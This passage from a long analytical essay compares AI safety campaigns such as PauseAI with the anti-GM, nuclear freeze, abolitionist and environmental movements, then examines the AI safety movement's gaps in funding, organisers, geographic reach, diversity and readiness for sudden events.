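Harrison replied that AI protesters differ from most GM protesters because some AI researchers share their fears. He thought a better comparison was the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded by people who had worked on the atomic bomb and wanted to warn about it. The distinction is fair, but other experts consider the risk of extinction small, and having some supporters who know the technology well does not make a campaign right.

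The GM case also shows how long restrictions can last. European farmers still grew almost no GM crops in 2018, more than twenty years after the scare. Voters used to a pause in AI development might likewise resist ending it, even after developers had met PauseAI's conditions. If the technology proved safe, patients would have waited longer for any medicines it helped to discover. Campaigners who think a long delay is much less dangerous than a premature restart may accept that harm, but they should acknowledge it.

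### What AI campaigns have and lack

In 2023 Harrison thought the main obstacle to a pause was a lack of political allies. AI campaigners now have some, including Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar in Congress and more than 70 British MPs and peers, but none of them runs a government. The Greens who helped keep GM crops out of Europe and close Germany's reactors were in government or about to enter it. Harrison cites a survey of 120 researchers in which 67 per cent said a sympathetic government was at least quite important to a protest movement's success.

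The campaigners also have a worried public, a recent trigger event in the Hugging Face attack, and a demand as easy to explain as the nuclear freeze. Forsberg's opponents could not fairly accuse her of asking America to disarm alone, and PauseAI's supporters can similarly point to its proposed treaty when someone brings up China.

AI safety campaigners have no easy substitute for the technology they oppose. European supermarkets could buy ordinary soya instead of GM soya, and Germany could burn more gas in place of nuclear power, but a government that pauses frontier AI has nothing comparable to offer the companies or generals who want it. The campaigners also cannot win one country at a time, as GM campaigners did, unless early victories lead to an agreement that covers the other countries.

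AI safety groups have not drawn crowds close to those of the nuclear freeze campaign. Even on the lower count, the New York march of 1982 was about 2,500 times the size of the London march in February 2026. The campaign against GM crops shows that a movement can sometimes win without a mass march, but it was not trying to end an arms race.

The freeze campaign's local votes would be easier to copy. Vermont town meetings voted on the treaty the campaigners wanted, but the local measures that went against the AI industry in November 2026 were about data centres. A few towns could vote on a resolution for an AI treaty at little cost, and the results would show whether people who object to a data centre also want governments to stop the AI race.

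## What do abolition and environmentalism teach about building a movement?

AI safety campaigners draw hope from the history of abolition and a warning from that of environmentalism. British campaigners took 20 years to win a ban on the slave trade and another 26 to win a law against slavery in most of the empire. American environmentalists won landmark laws with votes from both parties, but their cause later became one of the most partisan in the country.

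### How a small committee built a national campaign

In May 1787, twelve men in London formed a committee to end the British slave trade. Nine were Quakers, who could not become MPs because they refused to swear oaths. That year the prime minister, William Pitt, asked his friend William Wilberforce to speak for the campaign in the Commons, according to UK Parliament's *Wilberforce makes the case*.

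The committee campaigned against the slave trade first and left slavery itself for later. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) recommends the same approach to modern campaigners, who could start with a law that the public finds easier to accept but that still shrinks the industry. The paper was written for Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies past movements mainly to help people who campaign against animal farming.

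Thomas Clarkson, one of the twelve, collected evidence and carried it more than 35,000 miles around Britain. The Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Campaigning against Slavery* describes how he showed audiences the shackles that traders used, then asked people to form local groups, raise money and sign petitions. He described how British sailors died on slave ships to reach listeners who felt little for Africans.

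Local groups also contributed ideas. After Clarkson visited Plymouth in November 1788, its new committee used evidence from parliamentary hearings to draw the slave ship *Brookes* with captives packed between its decks. The drawing became the campaign's best-known image. Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* shows how carefully the town's leaders planned later petitions. In 1825 John Prideaux, a chemist, advised a neighbouring town to hold a private meeting first, where the organisers could draft the petition and decide who would say what in public.

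Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his autobiography in 1789 and toured Britain to promote it. Unlike Clarkson and Wilberforce, he could describe slavery from experience. In 1791 a ship's carpenter, James Towne, told a Commons committee what he had seen on slave ships. The former AI company employees who spoke to MPs in 2026 were similar witnesses, because they had also worked in the industry at issue.

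People without a vote could join the abolition campaign by giving up sugar that enslaved people had grown. At least 300,000 did so in the early 1790s, according to the BBC's *The abolitionist campaigns*, and women led much of the boycott. The Commons rejected an abolition bill by 163 votes to 88 in 1791. Within weeks the following spring, Parliament received 519 petitions with more than 390,000 signatures. Over a third of the petitions came from Scotland, where William Dickson had just spent three months touring for the committee, according to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*.

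About one person in 25 in Great Britain had signed. The same share today would be roughly 2.7 million people, whereas the parliamentary petition on superintelligence had 63 signatures at one count.

### Why the law took so much longer

In 1792 the home secretary, Henry Dundas, proposed adding the word "gradually" to a motion to end the slave trade, and the Commons passed the amended motion. The Lords then postponed the matter. *Henry Dundas* (Mullen, 2021) calls him a "great delayer", while his defenders argue that an immediate ban would have failed.

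By then France was in revolution, and enslaved people had risen up in its colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. British ministers began to fear crowds and petitions. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* notes that popular support sometimes harmed the cause because it frightened the government. When Sheffield sent a petition with 8,000 names in 1793, ministers could see it as a sign of unrest among working people rather than a reason to act.

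The campaigners made progress again in 1806 with a less conspicuous law, which stopped British traders from supplying foreign colonies with enslaved people. MPs could support it as a wartime measure against France. Parliament banned the entire British slave trade in 1807.

Campaigners founded a national society against slavery itself in 1823, but at first asked for better conditions and gradual abolition. History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024) dates the first real prospect of success to November 1830, when Earl Grey's Whig party took office. Younger abolitionists lost patience with gradualism and formed the Agency Committee in 1831 to demand immediate emancipation. That Christmas about 60,000 enslaved people rose in Jamaica, and the Commons heard how brutally the colonial authorities had put down the revolt.

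The resulting Act of 1833 was a compromise. It freed children under six immediately but made everyone else work as "apprentices" for several more years. Slave owners received £20 million in compensation, and the people they had enslaved got nothing. According to the Understanding Slavery Initiative, the Act also exempted Ceylon, Saint Helena and land owned by the East India Company. Further protest helped to end apprenticeship in 1838.

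### Is abolition a hopeful precedent?

Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, told Transformer that abolitionists were "very successful, very quickly, in changing the minds of the public". He is right about public opinion: the campaign began with twelve men and had gathered 390,000 signatures five years later. But Parliament took another 15 years to ban the slave trade. The precedent suggests that PauseAI could grow fast, as it hopes to, but that a pause may take longer to follow than it hopes.

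Miller also pointed out that slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and extremely costly to abolish. But the government paid slave owners to accept abolition, and the main demands of AI safety groups include no comparable payment to AI companies.

The revolts are a bigger difference, because enslaved people could make slavery more dangerous and expensive to maintain, whatever happened in London. AI safety campaigners have no ally with that kind of power. Historians disagree about how much the revolts mattered, and Huzzey cautions that evidence from one town cannot separate their effect on MPs from the effects of economics or moral concern. Their effect probably also depended on timing. The Saint-Domingue uprising began when ministers already feared revolution and seems to have set back the British campaign, while the Jamaican one came when a reforming government was in office.

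Abolitionists also benefited from events that took place long before their campaign and were outside any organiser's control. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, argues that the American Revolution created conditions in which a British movement could form.

British abolition offers one answer to people who say that no country will restrain itself first. Britain banned its slave trade at about the same time as the United States and before Spain, France or Portugal, then pressed those three to follow. It could do so because giving up the trade did not weaken the Royal Navy. A country that paused frontier AI alone, however, might lose the technological lead that gave it influence over the others.

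### How American environmentalism became partisan

Richard Nixon, a Republican president, signed the Endangered Species Act in 1973. Under Ronald Reagan, the Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Surveys in AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* show that in the late 1970s Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want more environmental spending. By the end of the 1980s the gap had closed.

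The partisan gap soon reopened. On similar questions, Gallup found a gap of 15 points in 1997 and more than 50 in 2021. That year the Pew Research Center found no significant partisan gap in seven of 17 rich countries, while the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the study for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, concludes that partisanship was not inevitable but resulted from a series of decisions.

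In the 1980s Al Gore, a Democratic congressman, led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Climate scientists and environmentalists worked with him but, in Heninger's view, never seriously looked for a Republican counterpart. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies formed a lobby in 1989 and allied with conservative think tanks. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that had mostly stayed out of party contests, endorsed Bill Clinton and Gore in 1992.

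Two failed policies then gave Republicans something to campaign against. In 1993 Clinton proposed an energy tax that covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit little carbon, and exempted favoured industries. The proposal failed, and Republicans won the House the next year. In 1997 the Senate unanimously opposed any climate treaty that restricted only developed countries. Gore still helped to conclude such a treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, but Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. Surveys before and after the debate found that total support for climate action had barely changed, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans away from it.

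### Could environmentalists have prevented it?

Votes in Congress suggest that the parties began to divide over the environment earlier than opinion polls do. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol, 2018) uses the scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives to members of Congress. Democrats scored higher from the first scorecard, for 1969–70, and party affiliation mattered more and more from the late 1970s, well before Clinton's energy tax. Karol also sees Reagan as the key figure in dividing the parties, although Heninger stresses Reagan's support for environmental treaties.

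Karol then tested whether the parties were divided just because they had come to represent different places. He compared Democratic and Republican senators from the same state, who answer to the same voters. They differed about as much as Democrats and Republicans across the whole Senate, so geography explains little of the divide.

*The rise of environmental polarization in Congress* (Lueck, Ramos Pastrana and Torrens, 2024) offers an explanation based on interests. As environmental laws began to impose visible costs, many fell on farming, mining and energy, which were already closer to the Republicans. Each side lobbied the party it could more easily influence. Donations fit this account. Republicans got 56 per cent of the fossil fuel industry's donations to the two parties in 1990 and 75 per cent in 2008, according to Inside Climate News' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on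 Environmental Issues, Group Says*.

But donations may also follow party positions. To isolate the effect of party, Lueck and colleagues studied elections so close that either candidate could have won. Electing the Republican lowered the winner's environmental score by 39 points in the House and 50 in the Senate. It also greatly increased the share of the winner's funding that came from the affected industries.

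Other research supports Heninger's emphasis on leaders. In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 polls with an analysis of news coverage and an experiment on 3,000 Americans. They argue that messages from leading Democrats provoked a backlash that made Republicans more sceptical about climate change. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2017), Tesler found that conservatives' doubts about warming, unlike their doubts about evolution, depended heavily on what politicians and commentators said.

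This makes it plausible that Gore's prominence put Republicans off, but activists may not have been able to find anyone to balance him. A LessWrong critic complained in *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* that Heninger seemed to think activists could have "magicked up a Republican Al Gore". The critic suspected that a clash with fossil fuel companies was unavoidable once climate policy threatened their profits.

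Environmentalists had at least some Republican support to build on. Dykstra notes in *A League of their own* that in 1980 Newt Gingrich, who later led the Republicans to victory in the House, scored 50 per cent on the League's scorecard, 15 points more than Gore. Heninger found that as late as 1995, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism. Environmentalists could probably have slowed the split by courting such conservatives, but it is much less clear that they could have prevented it.

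### Heninger's advice and AI politics in 2026

AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* contains six pieces of advice. Heninger warns against relying too much on one movement's history.

| Advice | Why he gives it | AI politics in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find allies in both parties | Environmentalists relied on Gore | Public First has a leader from each party, but most of the Republicans it backed in contested races lost |
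| Keep trying after a split begins | The partisan gap kept growing after the 1990s | Humans First recruits conservatives although Trump backs the industry |
| Avoid badly designed bills | The energy tax and Kyoto helped opponents | Prominent Democratic senators rejected the federal ban on data centres |
| Resist taking on allies' other causes | Green groups now take liberal positions on many subjects | Irreplaceable's walkout combined extinction with jobs, climate and surveillance |
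| Work on local issues | Local politics is less partisan | Almost all the local votes on data centres went against the industry |
| Be honest about facts and uncertainty | Exaggeration can destroy trust | Campaigners still disagree about how to describe extinction risk |

The advice about bills applies well to the data-centre ban proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Clinton's proposed energy tax was broader than the problem it was meant to address, which was carbon. The ban is similarly broad because it would stop data-centre construction, while safety campaigners mainly want to stop companies from training more powerful models. Such a bill can make opponents of people who might have accepted a narrower one.

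Voters' reactions are harder to fit to the environmental story. Republicans became much more critical of data centres during 2026, despite Trump's support for building them. Residents can judge noise or an electricity bill for themselves, but have to rely on other people's opinions about superintelligence. Party leaders may therefore find it easier to polarise views on extinction risk than views on data centres.

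Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that campaigners must avoid the polarisation seen over climate change "at all costs". His group welcomes anyone who supports its proposed solutions, whatever their worry about AI. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works on AI safety, doubted that this would work with broader anti-AI groups, and cited data centres' water use as an issue where the two sides cannot agree on the facts.

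### Lessons from more than one movement

Sentience Institute's *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* compares five of the institute's case studies and several by other researchers. The cases include British antislavery, Fair Trade, and American campaigns against abortion, against the death penalty, and for prisoners' rights.

The comparison favours recruiting professional groups and respected institutions before seeking mass participation. The fairly successful American campaign for moratoria on executions began with European political institutions, the American Bar Association and Supreme Court justices, and only later added grassroots groups. Earlier campaigners had started with grassroots work in the states, then turned to a legal strategy that won only a temporary victory.

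British abolition supports this order less well, because professional and popular campaigning grew at almost the same time. The institute describes the abolition committee as led by MPs, but most of its founders could not sit in Parliament, and petitions began arriving within about a year.

The institute found that lawmakers sometimes act without public support and that their own attitudes matter more. This conflicts with PauseAI's belief that politicians need visible support from voters. The institute thinks bypassing the public is easier on technical questions than moral ones, and harder where opponents can force a referendum. Campaigners could probably win a rule on testing AI models without public support, but a halt to frontier training would be too prominent and costly to pass unnoticed.

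The institute also found weak evidence that too much public attention can make a law harder to pass, especially an unpopular one. Yet the more successful movements spent a higher share of their resources on education and changing attitudes. The institute suggests such work may succeed by mobilising supporters rather than converting everyone else.

The institute had limited confidence in these findings. The researcher scored each movement partly by impression, used 43 different measures and looked for correlations among a handful of cases. Among 100 unrelated pairs of measures, about five would, on average, look significant by chance in the usual test. The institute therefore gives more weight to patterns that recur across movements, and little to any single case.

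| Lesson | Cases behind it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit professionals and institutions first | British antislavery, the death penalty, abortion | British petitions began almost at once |
| Limit an alliance to its shared goal | British antislavery, US environmentalism | Green groups may have taken on other causes only after the split |
| Use boycotts to build support for a law | British antislavery | An American boycott of slave-made goods attracted few people |
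| Find allies in both parties early | US environmentalism | The clash of interests may have been unavoidable |
| Do not demonise people in the industry | British antislavery | Nobody knows whether harsher language would have failed |

The last lesson from Anthis and Anthis supports PauseAI's side in its quarrel with PauseAI US over attacks on AI company employees, but one movement's history is not enough to settle the argument.

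### When does a broad alliance help?

These lessons conflict much less if campaigners distinguish a broad membership from a broad list of demands. Abolitionists needed to agree only about slavery. In Plymouth, the vicar John Hatchard signed a request for a meeting against slavery and another for a meeting against giving Catholics equal political rights. Someone who disagreed with him about Catholics could still sign the first request. If the anti-slavery committee had also taken a position on Catholic rights, it would have lost supporters who disagreed with that position.

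A narrow demand does not entirely remove the problem, because voters also judge a cause by who supports it. Gore could talk only about the climate and still remind Republicans of the Democratic Party. Whether that matters depends on how many votes a law needs. A British government with a secure majority can usually pass a law on its own, so campaigners may gain by allying with the party in power, as abolitionists did with the Whigs. But they risk losing the law when the government changes, unless the other main party has come to accept it.

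A US treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators who vote, or 67 if all of them do. A movement that won every senator in a party with 53 seats would still need 14 from the other side. The president could make an international agreement without the Senate, but a successor could abandon it. PauseAI wants a treaty, so new left-wing partners would help it only if they did not drive away the Republicans it needs. A city council vote on a data centre needs no such majority, so a local group can accept partners who would hurt a treaty campaign.

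## Where is mobilisation thin, and what would fill the gaps?

The AI safety movement is short of money and trained organisers, draws on a narrow range of people, and has little presence outside a few rich countries. Its members also know very little about which of their activities work. Many people who describe these gaps are asking for money to fill them, and campaigners have left some gaps open on purpose.

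### Three maps of the movement

Social Change Lab's *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) is the broadest study of how civil society is responding to the many kinds of harm from AI. It found a small response, mostly in richer countries, from campaigners who disagreed over whether to focus on present harms or on extinction. It recommended closer coordination, and funding to help local groups mobilise people. In a passage that Transformer quotes, it called most advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". That description is less true since the joint marches and walkouts of 2026, but the response is still mostly in richer countries.

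In mid-2025, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, interviewed about 30 people, mainly in Britain, from think tanks, policy research groups and grassroots campaigns. Almost every organisation wanted more public-facing advocacy. The interviewees probably know where the work is thin, but people in most fields want more of what they do. BlueDot also has an interest in finding gaps, because it needs students for its courses. The interviewees all worked on AI safety, so the study can't show what politicians or voters thought was missing.

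BlueDot also found that most groups did not know what the others were doing, so one might pay for an expensive opinion poll that other campaigners never heard about. Groups also made incompatible demands. One interviewee said this made campaigners look divided to the British government, which made it easier for the government to do nothing. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab suggested to Transformer that groups might find a common aim if they met regularly. Meetings would cost little, but a group that wants a permanent ban would still disagree with one that wants better testing. They could more easily agree on a short list of measures that none of them opposes.

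BlueDot's interviewees also wanted a more hopeful message. BlueDot thinks a politician could champion "ensuring Britain leads in safe AI innovation" more easily than preventing extinction, though an AI company could adopt that slogan without changing its plans. In Social Change Lab's message trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, so a hopeful message may suit politicians better than volunteers.

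In a mid-2026 appeal for donations, Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI gave the most detailed account of where mobilisation is thin. They know PauseAI's problems first-hand but have a reason to emphasise the ones that money could solve.

The table ranks six gaps by how strong the evidence is that they exist, not by how useful it would be to fill them.

| Rank | Gap | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
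| 1 | Measuring results | Campaigners admit it | Measurement takes time away from organising |
| 2 | Places | PauseAI reported no organised presence in Asia | New chapters there might have little influence |
| 3 | Money | PauseAI spent under $600,000 in three years | Most people who call this too little want donations |
| 4 | Trained organisers | PauseAI says newcomers arrive faster than it can take them in | Some chapters have room |
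| 5 | Range of people | Reporters and insiders describe a narrow base | There seems to be no published survey of members |
| 6 | Readiness for sudden events | PauseAI had used its rapid-response system once by mid-2026 | It has since signed up hundreds of people in a week |

### Which of Moyer's roles is emptiest?

The table sorts the main groups into Bill Moyer's four roles, two of which are change agents, who organise the public, and reformers, who work through institutions. The placements are rough because several groups play more than one role.

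| Role | Who fills it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists; authors and video makers | Ordinary people whom their neighbours already trust |
| Rebel | Stop AI; some Pull the Plug activists | Numbers, and a reputation distinct from other groups' |
| Change agent | PauseAI, PauseAI US, Humans in Control, Evitable, Encode | Organisers in most towns and most countries |
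| Reformer | ControlAI, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, Encode, The Midas Project | Organised voters who would defend a law after it passes |

Change agents are the scarcest relative to the work to be done, because they are needed nearly everywhere. Two organisers in each of Britain's 650 parliamentary constituencies would make 1,300 people, more than four times as many as marched in London in February 2026. Rebels are probably the fewest in number, since Stop AI is small and not all of Pull the Plug's members take direct action, but a handful of people can block a door. Da Rui and Fournes also think change agents are the scarcest, though they lead a group that fills that role.

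They define rebels unusually, as groups that build on general anti-AI feeling. By that definition there are plenty of rebels, because residents are fighting data centres in many American towns. Moyer defined rebels by their tactics, so a residents' group that writes polite letters to the council wouldn't count. PauseAI could work with such a group without becoming a rebel in Moyer's sense.

Famous scientists have taken the citizen's role, which makes it look full. They can show that the danger is credible, but not that worrying about it is normal. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that the movement needs "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to speak in their own communities. Social Change Lab pointed to a different gap in a 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence, the lack of a leading voice comparable to Greta Thunberg's. Hinton's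 warnings had made headlines, but news coverage then shifted to other topics.

### Nobody knows what works

PauseAI could not count how many people took part in its campaigns until it introduced its email tool in early 2026. By mid-year it was setting up a database to record whom its volunteers had contacted and what replies they got. A founder of PauseAI Australia, who works in IT, wrote in reply to da Rui and Fournes that measures in advocacy were vaguer than those in his day job and that his chapter was still working out how to track its results. This admission is good evidence, because people who want donations have little reason to say that they can't show what the money achieves.

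Donors can't easily compare groups either. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, November 2026) is a roundup of grassroots organisations. Most of them wrote their own entries, and Gates warned that nobody had independently verified the claims.

The easiest remedy would be for groups to share information they already have, such as polls, reply rates and accounts of failures. Da Rui and Fournes gave a small example when they admitted that PauseAI's first team retreat produced no clear results. Groups could also agree on what counts as a member. At present, one group may count everyone who has filled in a form, while another may count only people who pay a subscription.

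Experiments cost more. Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 to test messages about AI risk, or at least $25,000 for a smaller version with about 1,500 participants. The full sum is nearly 9 per cent of everything PauseAI had spent since 2023, so sharing the cost among several groups would make more sense.

Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, sees the opposite problem. He told Transformer that people in the field rarely try anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will work. Requiring a trial of every local meeting would make them even more cautious. Groups could reserve trials for expensive tactics they plan to repeat, and keep simple attendance records for the rest.

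### Little presence outside rich countries

Most of the chapters that da Rui and Fournes name are in Europe. By mid-2026 they had contacts in Asia but no organised presence. The gap extends beyond extinction campaigners. In *AI and Civil Society*, CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, calls for more voices from the Global South in coalitions that want strong rules on AI.

Da Rui and Fournes want Asian chapters because people in every country tend to assume that the others will never stop, and visible campaigns in several countries might weaken that belief. They acknowledge that some countries allow less grassroots organising than others, and the problem is greatest in China, where the government does not tolerate independent protest movements. PauseAI's German chapter sends a volunteer with flyers to a new city, but PauseAI probably could not do the same in Shanghai.

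Scientists may be better placed to influence China, through meetings such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao helps convene. Ordinary chapters are more realistic in Japan, South Korea, India and Taiwan. Taiwan and South Korea also make many of the advanced chips that frontier training requires, so a treaty limiting chip supply would need their cooperation.

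New chapters are less certain to achieve much. BlueDot's interviewees disagreed about whether even a British AI law would influence American regulation, although Britain has a respected AI Security Institute and good relations with Washington. A chapter with ten members in Seoul would start with much less influence. It would also need founders who live there and can adapt the message to local politics. PauseAI's plan also depends on money the group did not have.

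### How much money is missing?

PauseAI spent under $600,000 over three years, an average of less than $200,000 a year. Da Rui and Fournes describe what three larger budgets would pay for.

| Yearly budget | What PauseAI would do with it |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | Keep the executive team and hold two training conferences a year, at their present size |
| About $1 million | Hire directors of operations, policy and fundraising and two regional organisers; help new chapters, with a focus on Asia |
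| About $3.5 million | Employ five regional organisers, public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU, and a content team; run its first paid campaigns |

Even PauseAI's survival budget is at least 1.5 times its past average, mainly because the group now employs a professional team. The largest budget would be more than 17 times that average. Paid campaigns would also make it easier for opponents to claim that PauseAI had bought its public support.

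PauseAI was due to run out of money in October 2026, or about two months later if an expected donation arrived. Its British chapter was still marching in London in November, so the campaign had continued past October. But the British chapter has its own company, so the march does not show that the central organisation was secure. PauseAI does not appear to have announced whether it can pay its staff in 2027.

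Several other groups are much richer than PauseAI. The Future of Life Institute runs its own campaign and also gives grants, including one to PauseAI. The gap is widest with the election groups. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described super PACs that favour AI safety as a major funding force. Public First put its own spending at over $63 million, more than 100 times what PauseAI had spent in three years.

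Gates considers grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety, thinks short budgets make them too cautious to attempt anything ambitious, and wants donors to act within weeks. As the founder of Humans in Control, Gates has first-hand experience but also an obvious sympathy for such groups. Zvi (2025), who helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but that by 2025 many were outgrowing the fund's ability to support them. His remark also covers research and policy groups, so it suggests that good projects in general lack money, not that grassroots groups deserve it more.

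### Is it less than 0.1 per cent?

According to an AI-generated abstract of Social Change Lab's report, civic safety work receives under 0.1 per cent of global AI funding, though the researchers may have worded this more carefully. As a rough check, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which compiles figures from the data company Crunchbase and from company filings, puts private AI funding in 2025 at $211 billion. 0.1 per cent of that is $211 million, enough to fund about a thousand groups of PauseAI's size.

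Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $376.1 billion on buildings and equipment that year, although some of that spending had nothing to do with AI. Including it raises the threshold to about $587 million. Public campaigns almost certainly received less than either threshold, so the claim is very probably true.

Comparing campaigners' funding with the industry's spending on lobbying and elections would be more informative than comparing it with spending on data centres. Data centres cost far more than flyers and organisers' salaries, so that gap does not show that campaigners have too little. A movement with $200 million a year would be rich by the standards of most protest groups.

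### Whose money would it be?

Donors who became rich through AI could close much of the gap, but some supporters don't want them to. One reader of da Rui and Fournes' appeal wanted a group that would not "shortly be inundated with Anthropic money". He thought PauseAI US might suit him because its director condemns working for Anthropic.

A donor who owns shares in an AI company may sincerely fear extinction, but a pause would probably lower the value of those shares. A group that depended on such donors might hesitate to criticise that company. There is no good evidence that this has changed a grassroots group's demands, but outsiders can't check when the donor is anonymous, like Pull the Plug's backer in the AI industry. Anthropic's political donations raise the same problem on a larger scale.

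Membership fees would avoid dependence on large donors but grow slowly. PauseAI's French chapter, which da Rui and Fournes call its first self-sustaining one, employs its own staff and has more than a hundred paying members. If, for illustration, each member paid $10 a month, 100 members would raise $12,000 a year, and PauseAI would need 2,500 to cover its survival budget. Until then, it could publish its large donations and limit how much of its income comes from one person or company.

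### Enough volunteers, too few organisers

PauseAI's answer to its backlog of newcomers is what da Rui and Fournes call recursive organising, in which each organiser trains others to organise, as Ella Baker did in the American civil rights movement.

About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer with PauseAI in mid-2026. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of them turn up, each needs three months of an organiser's attention, and one organiser can manage 15 newcomers at a time. PauseAI would then be looking after about 200 newcomers at a time and would need 14 organisers. Under the same assumptions, it would have needed another 15 organisers almost at once in the week when 681 people signed up.

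The Australian founder said that, without help, he spent about six hours writing his first email to a politician and felt badly prepared for his first meeting with a politician's staff. His chapter now shares sample emails and compares the replies. An experienced volunteer can also join a newcomer's first meeting or go in their place. One volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after sending a single letter and asked a more experienced colleague to attend it.

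PauseAI's main training event is a conference called PauseCon. About 80 people from 15 countries attended the one in Brussels in February 2026. Within weeks, some had founded a Belgian chapter, and others had begun to explore suing governments for neglecting AI risk. People who travel to another country for training are already unusually committed, so they might have done some of this anyway. PauseAI could learn more by tracking what all 80 attendees do for a year than by listing a few successes.

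Chapters with spare capacity could help the busy ones. PauseAI's British chapter has built an online platform where volunteers choose tasks that suit their skills, location and free time, and the global organisation was considering it for every country. But the platform can't teach someone to run a tense meeting or keep a discouraged group together. AI safety has many fellowships for researchers but very few for organisers, so a paid six-month apprenticeship with an experienced campaigner might be a good use of a large donation.

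### Who is missing?

Transformer described the crowd at Stop the AI Race's San Francisco protest in March 2026 as "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white". This was one reporter's impression of one event, but insiders have made similar complaints. In a survey two years earlier, 17 prominent AI safety experts described the community's mistakes, and one of their main complaints was that it was too insular.

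The movement has too few women, even though a 2025 Seismic report cited by Transformer found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. If a local group of 80 men and 20 women had as many women as men, it would have 160 members, an increase of 60 per cent.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told a podcast in 2024 that the group's protests were often small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, recruiting more people from the same circles would do little to raise turnout, which is another reason to recruit outside them.

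Critics disagree about why the movement should broaden. Alex McCoy of Humans First argues that a movement should put the people most affected at its centre because they will fight hardest. Transformer's examples include recent graduates who can't find jobs and women humiliated by deepfakes. A reader commenting on the article asked why unemployed people should have more of a voice in AI safety, since a bad job market isn't a safety problem. That objection is fair if the purpose is to analyse extinction risk, but a campaign that wants to persuade a whole country needs people whom different communities trust, whatever its subject.

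Singh's eight-week Frame Fellowship trains video makers to explain AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, which should widen the audience. It may do less to bring nurses or shop workers into local groups, where they could influence what a campaign asks for. PauseAI could begin by anonymously asking new volunteers their age, sex and occupation, and comparing those who stay with those who leave. These figures would give critics and defenders better evidence of who takes part than photographs of marches.

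### Ready for what?

By mid-2026, PauseAI had used its rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos. PauseAI messaged volunteers about the release, and many said this helped them understand the news and explain it to others. This helped existing supporters but was a poor test of whether PauseAI could turn an event into political pressure. The Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation were better tests, but PauseAI has not shown that the people who signed up after those events changed any politician's position.

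Waging Nonviolence's article argues that trigger events mostly strengthen movements that already exist, which is a good reason to prepare. Such events are hard to predict. In June 2025, Social Change Lab suggested several possible triggers, including an autonomous weapon going wrong, a disastrous decision in health care, sudden mass unemployment and a huge data breach, but the Hugging Face attack a year later was none of these.

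A plan that works for any incident would therefore be more useful than a detailed plan for one. It could name the people who will speak to the press, list the politicians to contact on the first day, and give every new volunteer a local meeting to attend within a week. It would also need a specific request for those politicians, which PauseAI and policy groups such as ControlAI should agree on before the next incident. They could spend an afternoon rehearsing with an old news story to find out which steps take too long.

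### Gaps left open on purpose

PauseAI deliberately avoids general hostility to AI, although this costs it recruits. Its leaders believe that parts of the industry are trying to portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign agents, and that PauseAI would lose credibility if people saw it the same way. McCoy thinks the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, because a warning about extinction won't bring hundreds of people onto the streets. The London march did draw hundreds, but many came because of those other worries.

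Some of BlueDot's interviewees had a different reason for restraint, fearing that forcing a weak AI bill through Parliament would waste political support or endanger the AI Security Institute's privileged access to companies' models. Others saw a rare opportunity to pass a law. A group that stays quiet to protect the institute's access could reasonably change its mind if a company withdrew that access, or if a law guaranteed it.

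Leicht would leave most of the gaps open because he opposes building a popular movement at all. He thinks giving PauseAI another $3 million would increase the damage. But he acknowledged to Transformer that there was a huge knowledge gap between people who think of themselves as insiders and everyone else, and said he had no solution.

PauseAI is more willing to take up other complaints than its leaders' statements suggest. In France, its 2026 campaign about jobs produced demonstrations in several cities, an opinion article in *Le Nouvel Obs*, and more than 70 personal testimonies. A year later, PauseAI could ask the people who gave those testimonies whether they support a pause.
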